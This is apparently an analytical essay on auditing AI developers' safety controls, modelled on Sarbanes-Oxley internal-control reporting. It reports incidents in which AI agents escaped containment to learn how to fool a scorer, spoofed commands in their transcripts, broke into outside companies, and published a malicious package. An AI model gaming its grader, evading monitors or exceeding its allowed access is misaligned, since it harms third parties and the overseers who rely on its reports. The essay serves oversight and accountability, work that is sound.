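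After OpenAI repaired the store, agents got out again on 8 July through previously unknown flaws. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control over a cluster of OpenAI's own machines. The same day, OpenAI's tool raised the alert that led to the discovery, and responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported a break-in.

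The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning.

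They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, often because their own task was impossible. They had already worked out how to produce the secret text that counted as a solution, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did, but it covers little of what decides the grade. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The signals in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's repairs were out of scope, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no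 payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement in drafting, but stands by its conclusions.

About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained a small spoofed passage, in which the agent appeared to run one command but had run another. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, and an examiner would have to find out whether they do before relying on the transcripts.

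METR has since called for outside inquiries that go further. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes. A full inquiry could take weeks or months.

The harm was limited mostly by factors other than OpenAI's actions. Hugging Face replaced some of the stolen credentials during its own response, the agents were pursuing a test score rather than trying to cause damage, and many runs ended early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym, removed the package store from the research environment and initially cut off all outbound network traffic from agent workloads there. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven most of the attack.

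Together, the faults are a material weakness, even if each might have escaped that grade alone. The best argument for calling them a significant deficiency is that the containment was reasonable for its time, because the agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's software that no ordinary design review would have found. The main model was also a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and no customer data was affected. But the message board required no unknown flaw in May, and responders knew on 27 June that agents were using the package store to get around their limits. A prudent official who knew both facts would have stopped the run.

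### Anthropic's models on the open internet

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own evaluation records for similar escapes. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the findings from 141,006 runs. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and asked them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. The models could in fact reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environments.

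In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The two victims that Anthropic had reached before its announcement had not noticed the attacks.

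In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the first search had missed. They included a fourth break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, dating from January 2026. The earliest known incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months, not the three months that the July account had implied.

Anthropic has acknowledged that it was largely relying on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar adds that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. Luck helped limit the harm. PyPI's security systems removed the package, and the research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the same session, it usually continued the attack. A real control also limited the harm, because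 the evaluations ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data.

In July, Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as their developers intend. This argument concerns the cause of the incidents and is not a reason to grade them more leniently, because an open network connection is equally serious whichever team caused it. Anthropic has since revised the argument and now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

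Only six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, about one in 23,500, and the models used basic techniques and kept to the task they had been given. This is a better argument for a significant deficiency, but the rate is the wrong one for grading containment. The examiner needs to know how likely harm is once the barrier is open, and most of the runs may never have had an open connection. Anthropic later built a simulated evaluation with a similar misconfiguration, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. For two newer models, the figure was about 30 per cent. Anthropic is uncertain how well these results reflect real conditions, but they still make another break-in through an open connection much more than a remote possibility.

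Anthropic's case is closer to the boundary than OpenAI's, because in Anthropic's case no responder saw an alert and let the agents continue. An examiner who counted only catastrophic harm could reasonably choose the lower grade. Under the broader definition, which includes any break-in at another organisation, it is a material weakness. Two of the signs of a material weakness are also present, since another company's disclosure prompted the search and Anthropic had to correct its first account.

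METR is to investigate these incidents too. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. These terms are less restrictive than the six days and fixed dates METR had at OpenAI, and could let it examine how long the connections were open.

### A filter that was off and a training rule that failed

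Anthropic's biological-weapons filter and its log were off for eleven months on contractor platforms that about 50,000 people had access to. These people produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, which draws on the company's August risk report. Their employers were supposed to vet them, but many firms had no screening that would have stopped people seeking help with such weapons. Anthropic thinks a dangerous person could probably have got a job at one of these firms.

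The company later had a model search every message the contractors had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate tests of the models. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That result is the best argument for a lower grade, but auditors reject this kind of argument because a search for what happened can't show what could have happened without the filter. The fault made possible a harm that the filter existed to prevent, the log that might have compensated failed at the same time, and vetting was weak. These facts make the failure the clearest material weakness of the four, although it is the only one of the first three not known to have harmed anyone. Anthropic has also restated its February risk rating from very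 low to low, much as a company restates its accounts.

The other fault was in model training. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning that a model writes out, the model may learn to hide what it is doing from the monitors that read it, so Anthropic has a rule against such training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that several misconfigurations caused "a fraction of runs" to break the rule by accident. The post does not give the size of the fraction or how long the fault lasted. The fault was one reason for the month-long freeze on training environments in April 2026. Anthropic rebuilt the system, added technical barriers to the same mistake, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before use.

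This fault does not directly cause harm. It resembles a weakness in the controls over who can change an accounting program, which does not make any entry wrong but reduces confidence in every check that depends on the program. The grade depends on how much the developer relies on reading its models' reasoning. The fault is a significant deficiency if this is one check among several, but there is a strong case for grading it a material weakness if this is the main way to detect a deceptive model. In the developer's favour, Anthropic found the fault itself and stopped changes to the environments while it made repairs. It has not linked the accidental training to the misleading reasoning in the Mythos 5 break-in, for which it found no single cause.

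### How long a repair must hold

A developer that has repaired a control will want to call it effective again. The PCAOB requires the new control to have run for "a sufficient period" for the auditor to test its design and operation, but does not specify a number of days. Because the period must be long enough for this testing, it depends mainly on how often the control operates.

At 12,000 alerts a year, the rate in the earlier example, a repaired review process would handle the 59 alerts needed for a 5 per cent limit in about two days. Two days would be too short a test of the reviewers, though, since it might not include a weekend or a new model. A weekly check of who has access to model weights would take more than a year to operate 59 times, and a release gate that handles 40 changes a year would take about 18 months. For controls that operate this rarely, the examiner has to inspect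 every case, accept weaker evidence or create extra occasions to test the control.

For example, OpenAI did too little testing of its July repair. After the package store failed, the company removed the shared login, blocked the routes that agents had used, and brought a rebuilt store online early on 6 July. That day, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses and failed. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July an agent reached the internet again, less than 47 hours after the rebuild.

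Three failed attempts would have been weak evidence even if they had been a random sample of future ones. With no successes in three trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is 63 per cent. The agents were also searching for new routes, so the next attempt was likely to differ from the last. The repair closed the known routes but left in place a server that thousands of agents could probe.

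For a containment control, the number and quality of escape attempts matter more than the number of days it has been in use. Anthropic now asks outside partners to have the model try to break out of the closed environment before the evaluation starts, under close supervision and without internet access. It also wants the network settings checked before every evaluation. A developer can produce hundreds of attempts this way before relying on the control, but needs to repeat them whenever it brings in a more capable model.

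Replaying the original failure is a useful minimum test of a repair. When Anthropic tested its defences on the recorded incidents, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught them reliably. Its filters against cyberattacks would have blocked the three main incidents, and its filter against dangerous actions by autonomous agents in its products would have blocked two of the three. These results show that the repairs are designed to stop known attacks. They don't show whether the monitors have operated in every evaluation since then, which can only be checked in the records from those evaluations.

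Fixing a control also doesn't change the grade given to its earlier failure. Even if OpenAI had a well-tested barrier by December, a report on its controls for the year would still have to include a material weakness from May to July.

### Why a quiet period proves little

On 22 July 2026, Anthropic knew of no case in which its models had broken into outside systems during an evaluation. By looking harder, it found three, which it announced on 30 July, and then a fourth, the oldest, by the end of August.

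Suppose a developer knows of no serious incidents in a year. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate and the developer notices all of them, the 95 per cent upper limit on that rate is three a year, because a rate of three would still produce a year with no incidents 5 per cent of the time (e^−3). If the developer notices only one incident in five, the limit rises to 15 a year. To show by this method that a disaster happens less than once a century, the developer would need about 300 years without one, with no change in its models.

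A period without known incidents is also weak evidence that a particular control works. Suppose an examiner thinks a control is equally likely to be sound or broken, and that a broken one would lead to a known incident in one quarter out of ten. After one quarter without a known incident, the chance that the control is broken falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. After four such quarters, it is still 40 per cent.

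A deliberate search can make the absence of incidents more informative. After finding the January break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is far better evidence than silence, but the four known incidents are the only check on the search's accuracy. Even if they were a random sample of all serious incidents and the search found all four, it could still be missing up to 53 per cent of serious incidents, at 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. It could get a tighter estimate by hiding a few hundred transcripts, altered to show different kinds of break-in, among the 481 million and counting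 how many the search finds.

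## What management and internal auditors state

A developer that has searched its records and graded its faults has most of what it needs for a management assertion, the statement in which a company's leaders say whether its controls were effective. Take the developer whose monitor of internal agents read no logs from 1 March until engineers repaired it on 1 June. Modelled on financial reporting, its assertion for the year might read:

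> We are the chief executive and the head of security, and we are responsible for monitoring our internal agents. We assessed this monitoring against the criteria we published on 1 January and concluded that it was not effective from 1 January to 31 December. The monitor read no sessions from 1 March to 31 May, which we grade as a material weakness. We repaired the monitor on 1 June and know of no other material weakness.

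This text names its signers, its criteria and the period it covers, gives a conclusion, and discloses a weakness. A sixth element, a penalty for false statements, has to come from the law. A statement that lacks any of the six is easier to sign but less useful to readers. Without fixed criteria, the developer could decide in December that three months without monitoring met its standard. If the statement covered no set period, the developer could report just that the monitor works now. The penalty gives the signers a reason to demand evidence from their staff before they sign.

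### What developers publish

Among large developers' publications, Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a management statement that risk controls worked over a period. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each report describes the company's risk controls as of a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication, and discusses how effective they are. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, must both approve it. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors.

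A report's coverage date is a single day, but the policy also applies to the time between reports. Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with what a report described or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", including temporary ones. If this worked perfectly, a reader could combine two reports into an account of the months between them, much as investors can read a company's annual assessment alongside its quarterly notices of changed controls. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filter had been off on contractor platforms. But Anthropic decides what is noteworthy, and it can report only the deviations it has found. According to The Next Web, it acknowledged that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

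Anthropic's Risk Reports also differ from an accounting assessment because they conclude with a level of risk, such as "low", rather than a verdict on each control. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the missing filter had raised real-world risk, so a reader who saw only the biological risk rating would not learn that the filter had been missing for eleven months.

Anthropic also changed its criteria during the year, putting five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic (2026) says a change in May better matches the threat it is worried about. That change moved the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people seeking them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's models might have met the old threshold. According to The Next Web, the company says they may significantly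 help people seeking such weapons but do not meet the new threshold.

The new wording may well be better, but a developer could report its result under both wordings. A company that changes an accounting principle normally has to do something similar, restating earlier figures so that investors can compare them. The blogger thezvi no longer takes such thresholds literally, because he expects developers to amend any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses.

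An OpenAI system card describes the tests and controls for a model at its release, so it can show what OpenAI found beforehand but not whether the controls kept working afterwards. It doesn't include an officer's certification.

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set out what each company intends to do, not what it has done. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" about important decisions, including whether to pause development. This wording makes it hard for outsiders to establish later whether a company kept its word. Only four of the 12 frameworks assessed describe an executive risk officer or a similar role, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not.

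Anthropic filed a prospectus in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its senior officers and most of its directors have to sign the filing, and US securities law makes them liable to investors for material false statements in it. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. These pages describe what could go wrong but contain no assessment of the company's controls.

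Anthropic warns investors that its classifiers and monitoring systems may be circumvented, outdated or inadvertently disabled, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An investor can't tell from such a warning whether a control has already been disabled, or for how long. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes a draft in which Anthropic calls models' possible awareness of its evaluations a significant limit on its ability to assess their safety. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the filing's warning that models that help to build their successors could also pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". Even so, thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger to investors considerably.

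| Document | Signer | Criteria | Time covered | Conclusion on controls | Weaknesses disclosed | Penalty for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Two named officers approve, without certifying | Anthropic's own policy, amended during the year | A date, plus known deviations since the last report | A level of risk, with discussion of controls | Those Anthropic finds and considers noteworthy | California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk |
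| OpenAI's system cards | None | OpenAI's own framework | One model's release | Results of tests before release | Limits found in those tests | As above |
| Frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | None | The company's own thresholds | The future | None | None | As above, plus California fines for breaking the framework |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Senior officers and directors | None for risk controls | Mostly the future | No guarantee that they are adequate | Mostly possibilities | Liability under securities law |

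None of these documents has all six elements. Anthropic makes its most detailed claims about controls in the Risk Reports, but no one certifies those claims. Its signed claims are in the prospectus, which promises little about controls. Once its shares are listed, its chief executive and chief financial officer will have to certify the company's accounts every quarter, but a Risk Report will still need only approval.

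### The safety case

Developers often defend their controls with a safety case, which Stelling and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. Developers usually argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that controls would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it, or that the model is unlikely to try.

Anthropic's August 2026 report contains an argument of this kind about misaligned models. As thezvi sets it out, Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each part it breaks the risk into three factors:

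risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that controls do not stop

Anthropic then defends a series of claims about these factors. One of the most important is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to carry out a harmful plan without revealing it in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims fail if this one is false. thezvi accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can fill in the numbers. He also disputes Anthropic's claim that its list of eight specific routes to catastrophe is sufficient, because the events at OpenAI mostly involved incidental harm that such a list would miss.

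Whether the controls operated affects only the last factor, but the effect can be large. Suppose a monitor receives 99 per cent of agents' sessions and stops 90 per cent of the harm in those it receives. It then fails to stop 1 − 0.99 × 0.9, or about 11 per cent, of the harm. If the monitor is down for 92 days and attempts at harm are spread evenly over the year, that share rises to about 33 per cent. The year's risk is then about three times the figure in the safety case, even though every number in it was correct when the developer wrote it.

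A management assertion could supplement a safety case by reporting whether a control operated in the past. It can't replace the safety case, because a control that operated all year may still be badly designed.

In May 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its controls against misuse were sufficient, citing evidence that included attacks by human testers and automated evaluations. Anthropic warned that the controls' effectiveness "may shift dynamically" and described how it would keep checking. The lapse in its filters on the contractor platforms began that same month. Attacks on the filters could show how hard they were to defeat, but not that an internal setting had switched them off.

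Safety cases also go out of date. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that, in the summer of 2025, the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. The evidence in Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) mostly ran to 20 August, and Anthropic published the report 69 days later, on 28 October. The current 30-day limit is an improvement. A developer could go further by attaching conditions to each safety case, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings, and stating in its next assertion whether those conditions held throughout the period.

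### A Sarbanes-Oxley Act for AI

Two proposals from 2026 would turn voluntary statements into legal duties. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a preprint published in February, observes that developers report their own capabilities and safety tests without outside verification or personal liability. It compares this with the conditions that led to the accounting scandals, and proposes personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. Much of the paper concerns harm to individual users, such as suicides linked to chatbots. It would therefore also require companies to disclose humanlike features in their products, and forbid them to shift blame onto an AI system by treating it as a legal person.

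Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, made a narrower proposal in *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times, November 2026). She takes the causes of Anthropic's break-ins as evidence that safety is partly a matter of organisation, and securities regulation already tries to prevent organisational failures. She argues that public pressure for AI safety rules has been weak in the United States partly because failures don't cost voters money directly, but that they will once pensions hold shares in AI developers.

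Zhang would bring critical AI safety controls under the existing system of financial disclosure and auditing. The rules could require continuous oversight, regular assessments by independent auditors, and scrutiny by regulators of material weaknesses in safety controls. This could be quicker than building a new system because regulators, auditors and penalties already exist.

The weakness of Zhang's system is that investors and the public can lose very different amounts. Shareholders can lose at most what they invested, while an engineered disease could kill people who own no shares. An auditor asking only what matters to investors might also ignore smaller harms. CBS News expects Anthropic's value to top $1 trillion, and a break-in at another company that cost $50 million would be 0.005 per cent of that. The system would need a threshold based on harm to outsiders as well as on the share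 price. It would also apply mainly to listed companies, so a developer could avoid it by staying private.

The most serious practical objection to Zhang's plan is that she does not say which criteria an auditor would use. Anthropic concedes this difficulty in its own policy. It now asks developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe instead of prescribing fixed levels of protection, and accepts that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument.

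As a first step, each developer could assert that it had followed its own published framework, in the version in force when the period began. Anthropic did something similar in October 2024, when it listed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy, including a set of evaluations finished three days after a three-month deadline. It also extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. If the criteria were fixed for each period, the new deadline could apply only from the next period, and the late tests would still count as a deviation. But this approach rewards vague promises, because a company can't exceed a limit it hasn't set. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. A regulator would have to add a few measurable criteria, such as the lowest acceptable coverage for agents with access to model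 weights.

The objection about cost is weaker, at least for the largest developers. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. Specialists are scarcer than money, and engineers who collect evidence for an auditor have less time to repair controls. The expense and the lost time would both burden smaller companies more. Congress exempted small listed companies from the auditor's report on their controls, but an exemption by size would be risky here because a small company could train a dangerous model. Basing the duty on what a model can do would be safer.

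Formalism, where staff produce a signed form for every step while the control itself does little, is harder to prevent. Three of the four entries in Anthropic's 2024 list concern the timing or design of evaluations, and the fourth concerns an ambiguity in the policy's wording. A check of that sort would catch a report that was three days late but could easily miss a filter that was switched off. Planted cases and comparisons with independent lists of products or sessions are a better defence than more paperwork, because staff can't satisfy them by filling in a form.

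The penalties could also discourage developers from looking for faults. Officers certify financial reports based on what they know, so an executive who never orders a search has less to disclose. If two developers each had ten serious faults, and one found and published eight after a thorough search while the other found and published one, most readers would think the second was safer. Anthropic says it discloses its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps, but according to The Next Web no rival has published anything comparable about its own controls.

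Lawmakers can limit this incentive by requiring developers to search for faults. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already requires officers to evaluate controls, not just report what they know. Prospectus liability is another useful model, because directors can defend themselves by showing that they made a reasonable investigation. An AI rule could punish executives who skipped a required search more severely than those who found and reported a fault. Developers should then state in their assertions how much they searched, so that readers can fairly compare one that reports eight faults with one that reports a single fault.

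### Internal audit

Executives also need someone inside the company to test their statements before they sign them. Internal auditors examine a company's own controls and report directly to the board, so that the managers they examine cannot easily suppress their findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work such a team could do at an AI developer into three levels. The table shows the paper's assessment of how quickly findings become outdated, alongside questions that internal auditors could ask about a monitor of internal agents.

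| Level | Question about the monitor | How fast findings age | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does it recognise harmful sessions, including new kinds? | Fast | High |
| System | Does every session reach it, and does someone act on its alerts? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Can the person who receives an alert stop the agents, even against a manager's wishes? | Slowest | Low |

Governance audits are cheap because they rely mainly on interviews, documents and walkthroughs, but they can miss what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies but did not patch known software weaknesses before attackers exploited them in 2017. System-level audits are most useful for claims about a whole year because they test whether controls work in live operation. They can establish that a filter ran on every platform,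 but measuring how often attackers got past it requires a model-level audit.

A developer can staff its internal audit team with its own employees, outsource all the work to an outside firm, or keep a chief audit executive who brings in specialists. Employees know the systems and don't need to send secrets outside the company, but outsiders may not trust them. Employees who helped build a control also can't credibly audit it until a waiting period has passed. An outside firm may look more independent, but it needs wide access to sensitive material and may sell the developer other services.

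Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement because it lets a developer give only its own staff the most sensitive access, but this restriction weakens the evidence. They report that when METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence. Auditors would class this as mostly inquiry, the weakest kind of test. An internal auditor with access to the logs could have checked the answers first.

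Internal auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between annual audits. They recommend annual reviews for governance and the more stable systems, with quarterly or half-yearly reviews for the fastest-changing areas, especially after a serious incident. Quarterly audits are rare in any industry because a single one can take weeks and takes up the reviewed teams' time. Continuous auditing, in which software checks records as they arrive, can cover the time between reviews but needs specialists and expensive systems.

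Auditors can also carry out rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance. Even these would be too slow to stop an incident under way. A six-week review that began with OpenAI's alert on 27 June 2026 would have finished on 8 August, almost four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Internal auditors could have checked beforehand whether responders knew when to stop a run.

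The more access auditors have, the stronger their evidence can be. Interviews and incident records are stronger evidence than policies and organisation charts, but the best evidence is in the logs and systems themselves, which someone might also try to steal. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving different auditors different levels of access, having them work in a closed environment, and limiting how much material they can see and for how long.

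Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for regular internal reviews of how the company carries out its commitments. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on those reports. But the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, interprets it, approves the Risk Report and receives many of the complaints. An internal auditor with all those roles would be auditing their own work. Anthropic reduces this conflict by letting staff take complaints to another executive and by sending complaints about the officer to at least one board member.

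For the August 2026 report, Anthropic also had its model Claude Mythos 5 review the draft internally. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that described the section as candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms: one part was more reassuring than the full record supported; a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the report relied, had failed repeatedly; and Anthropic had redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment.

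Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, although it did not revise the report to address them fully. The reviewer had broader access than many outside reviewers receive, and criticisms that a company publishes against its own interest deserve some weight. The review's favourable parts deserve much less, because Anthropic made the reviewer, chose its task and had it assess a report about Anthropic's own models.

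### How the frameworks score on oversight

Few developers promise internal audits of their severe-risk controls. Stelling and colleagues, mostly from the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance, which includes audit. A company scored 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject, and could score up to 100 per cent. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

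| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal audit, which means that their frameworks give internal auditors no stated part in managing severe risks. These companies may still have internal auditors, who are standard at listed companies. This may be the easiest gap to close, because a company could extend the work of a team it already has. The scores support that view. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent. Matching the best on every criterion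 for analysing risks, where methods are less developed, would give only 39 per cent.

The scores measure only what companies promise, so a company with strong internal practices and a short framework would do badly, and one that broke detailed promises could do well. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The scoring also takes judgement. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI had also helped G42 write the framework that came third, which the assessment discloses.

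SaferAI's 2024 edition considered all of a company's public documents, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the later assessment, first published in December 2025. A revision of that assessment mentions Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 but does not score it. Anthropic's 34 per cent still refers to the May 2025 version of the policy, which did not yet require Risk Reports.

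## Examination by outsiders

Readers who want more than a developer's own word that its controls worked depend on outsiders with enough access to check it.

Outsiders can do three different jobs. For the monitor of internal agents, they might check whether staff followed the developer's procedures, such as opening every alert within 24 hours. This is close to what auditors call testing operating effectiveness. They might instead judge whether the monitor would catch an agent stealing model weights, which it could fail to do even if staff did everything right. This is close to testing the monitor's design. Or they might work inside the company for months, reading alerts as they arrive and asking staff why they closed them, which is more like bank supervision than a financial audit.

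### Compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an outsider could check whether a developer is following its own framework. The paper distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to control the risk. It avoids the word "audit" because audits tend to be more formal and to give more assurance.

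A developer that commissions a compliance review has to settle six questions, and the paper offers three sets of answers.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that evaluates models | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| What do they see? | Public documents, organisation charts | Also internal reports, system documentation and staff interviews | Also evidence of how staff apply the procedures, monitoring systems and code |
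| What do they measure against? | The framework as written | A short list of controls drawn from it | A full list of controls |
| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What happens after a breach? | No delay to any plans | Some plans wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some plans wait until it complies in key areas |
| When? | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

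The minimalist version of the review would provide almost no evidence of whether a control operated. The reviewer would see how the company meant to organise itself, and the public would learn only that a review had taken place.

The criteria a reviewer tests against matter as much as the reviewer's access. Suppose a framework promises to "monitor high-risk internal use". A reviewer who applies those words literally can check little more than whether some monitoring exists. The promise might instead be translated into three specific controls: the monitor reads every session by agents with access to model weights, a trained reviewer opens each alert within 24 hours, and a second person approves any change to the alert threshold. A reviewer can test each of these against records and count the deviations. Homewood and colleagues also describe a method that scores how mature each process is.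 A maturity score could show that the company has moved from one engineer's habits to a documented routine, but not how many alerts went unread in a given month. Whoever writes the specific controls has a lot of influence over the result, so the reviewer should at least approve them.

Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that staff tend to perform better when they expect a check. Staff may also tell reviewers things they haven't told senior managers, though they may censor themselves too. The clearest danger is to security, because reviewers learn where the weaknesses are. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In the best-known example, an Amazon Web Services insider found a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One.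 Developers can limit reviewers' access, as Gomez and colleagues suggest for internal auditors, and log what reviewers read.

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had both committed to commissioning such reviews. Anthropic's policy at the time called for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review did not cover the substance of the outcomes. No report from such a review appears to be public. The detailed public accounts of lapses, such as the October 2024 list and the disclosures of 2026, come from Anthropic itself. Its current policy still includes regular internal reviews of how the company carries out its commitments, but the published outside reviews mostly concern its risk reports.

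### Reviews of risk reports

METR, the evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has published several of these reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR said afterwards that its practices would not be adequate if a developer tried to game the review. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, again with the unredacted text, and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly.

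The review that METR (2026) published in May was much more critical. Anthropic's February Risk Report had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development was very low. It based this partly on a staff survey about using the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse answer options and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, mainly its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

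METR agreed with Anthropic's claim but found that the company's evidence did not support it. A reader who saw only the verdict would have missed the second, more useful finding. METR's own argument also has a weakness, because a company whose model had automated a field might not announce it. METR published one review of the original report and another of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended the original. Without the first review, readers might have seen only the revised version.

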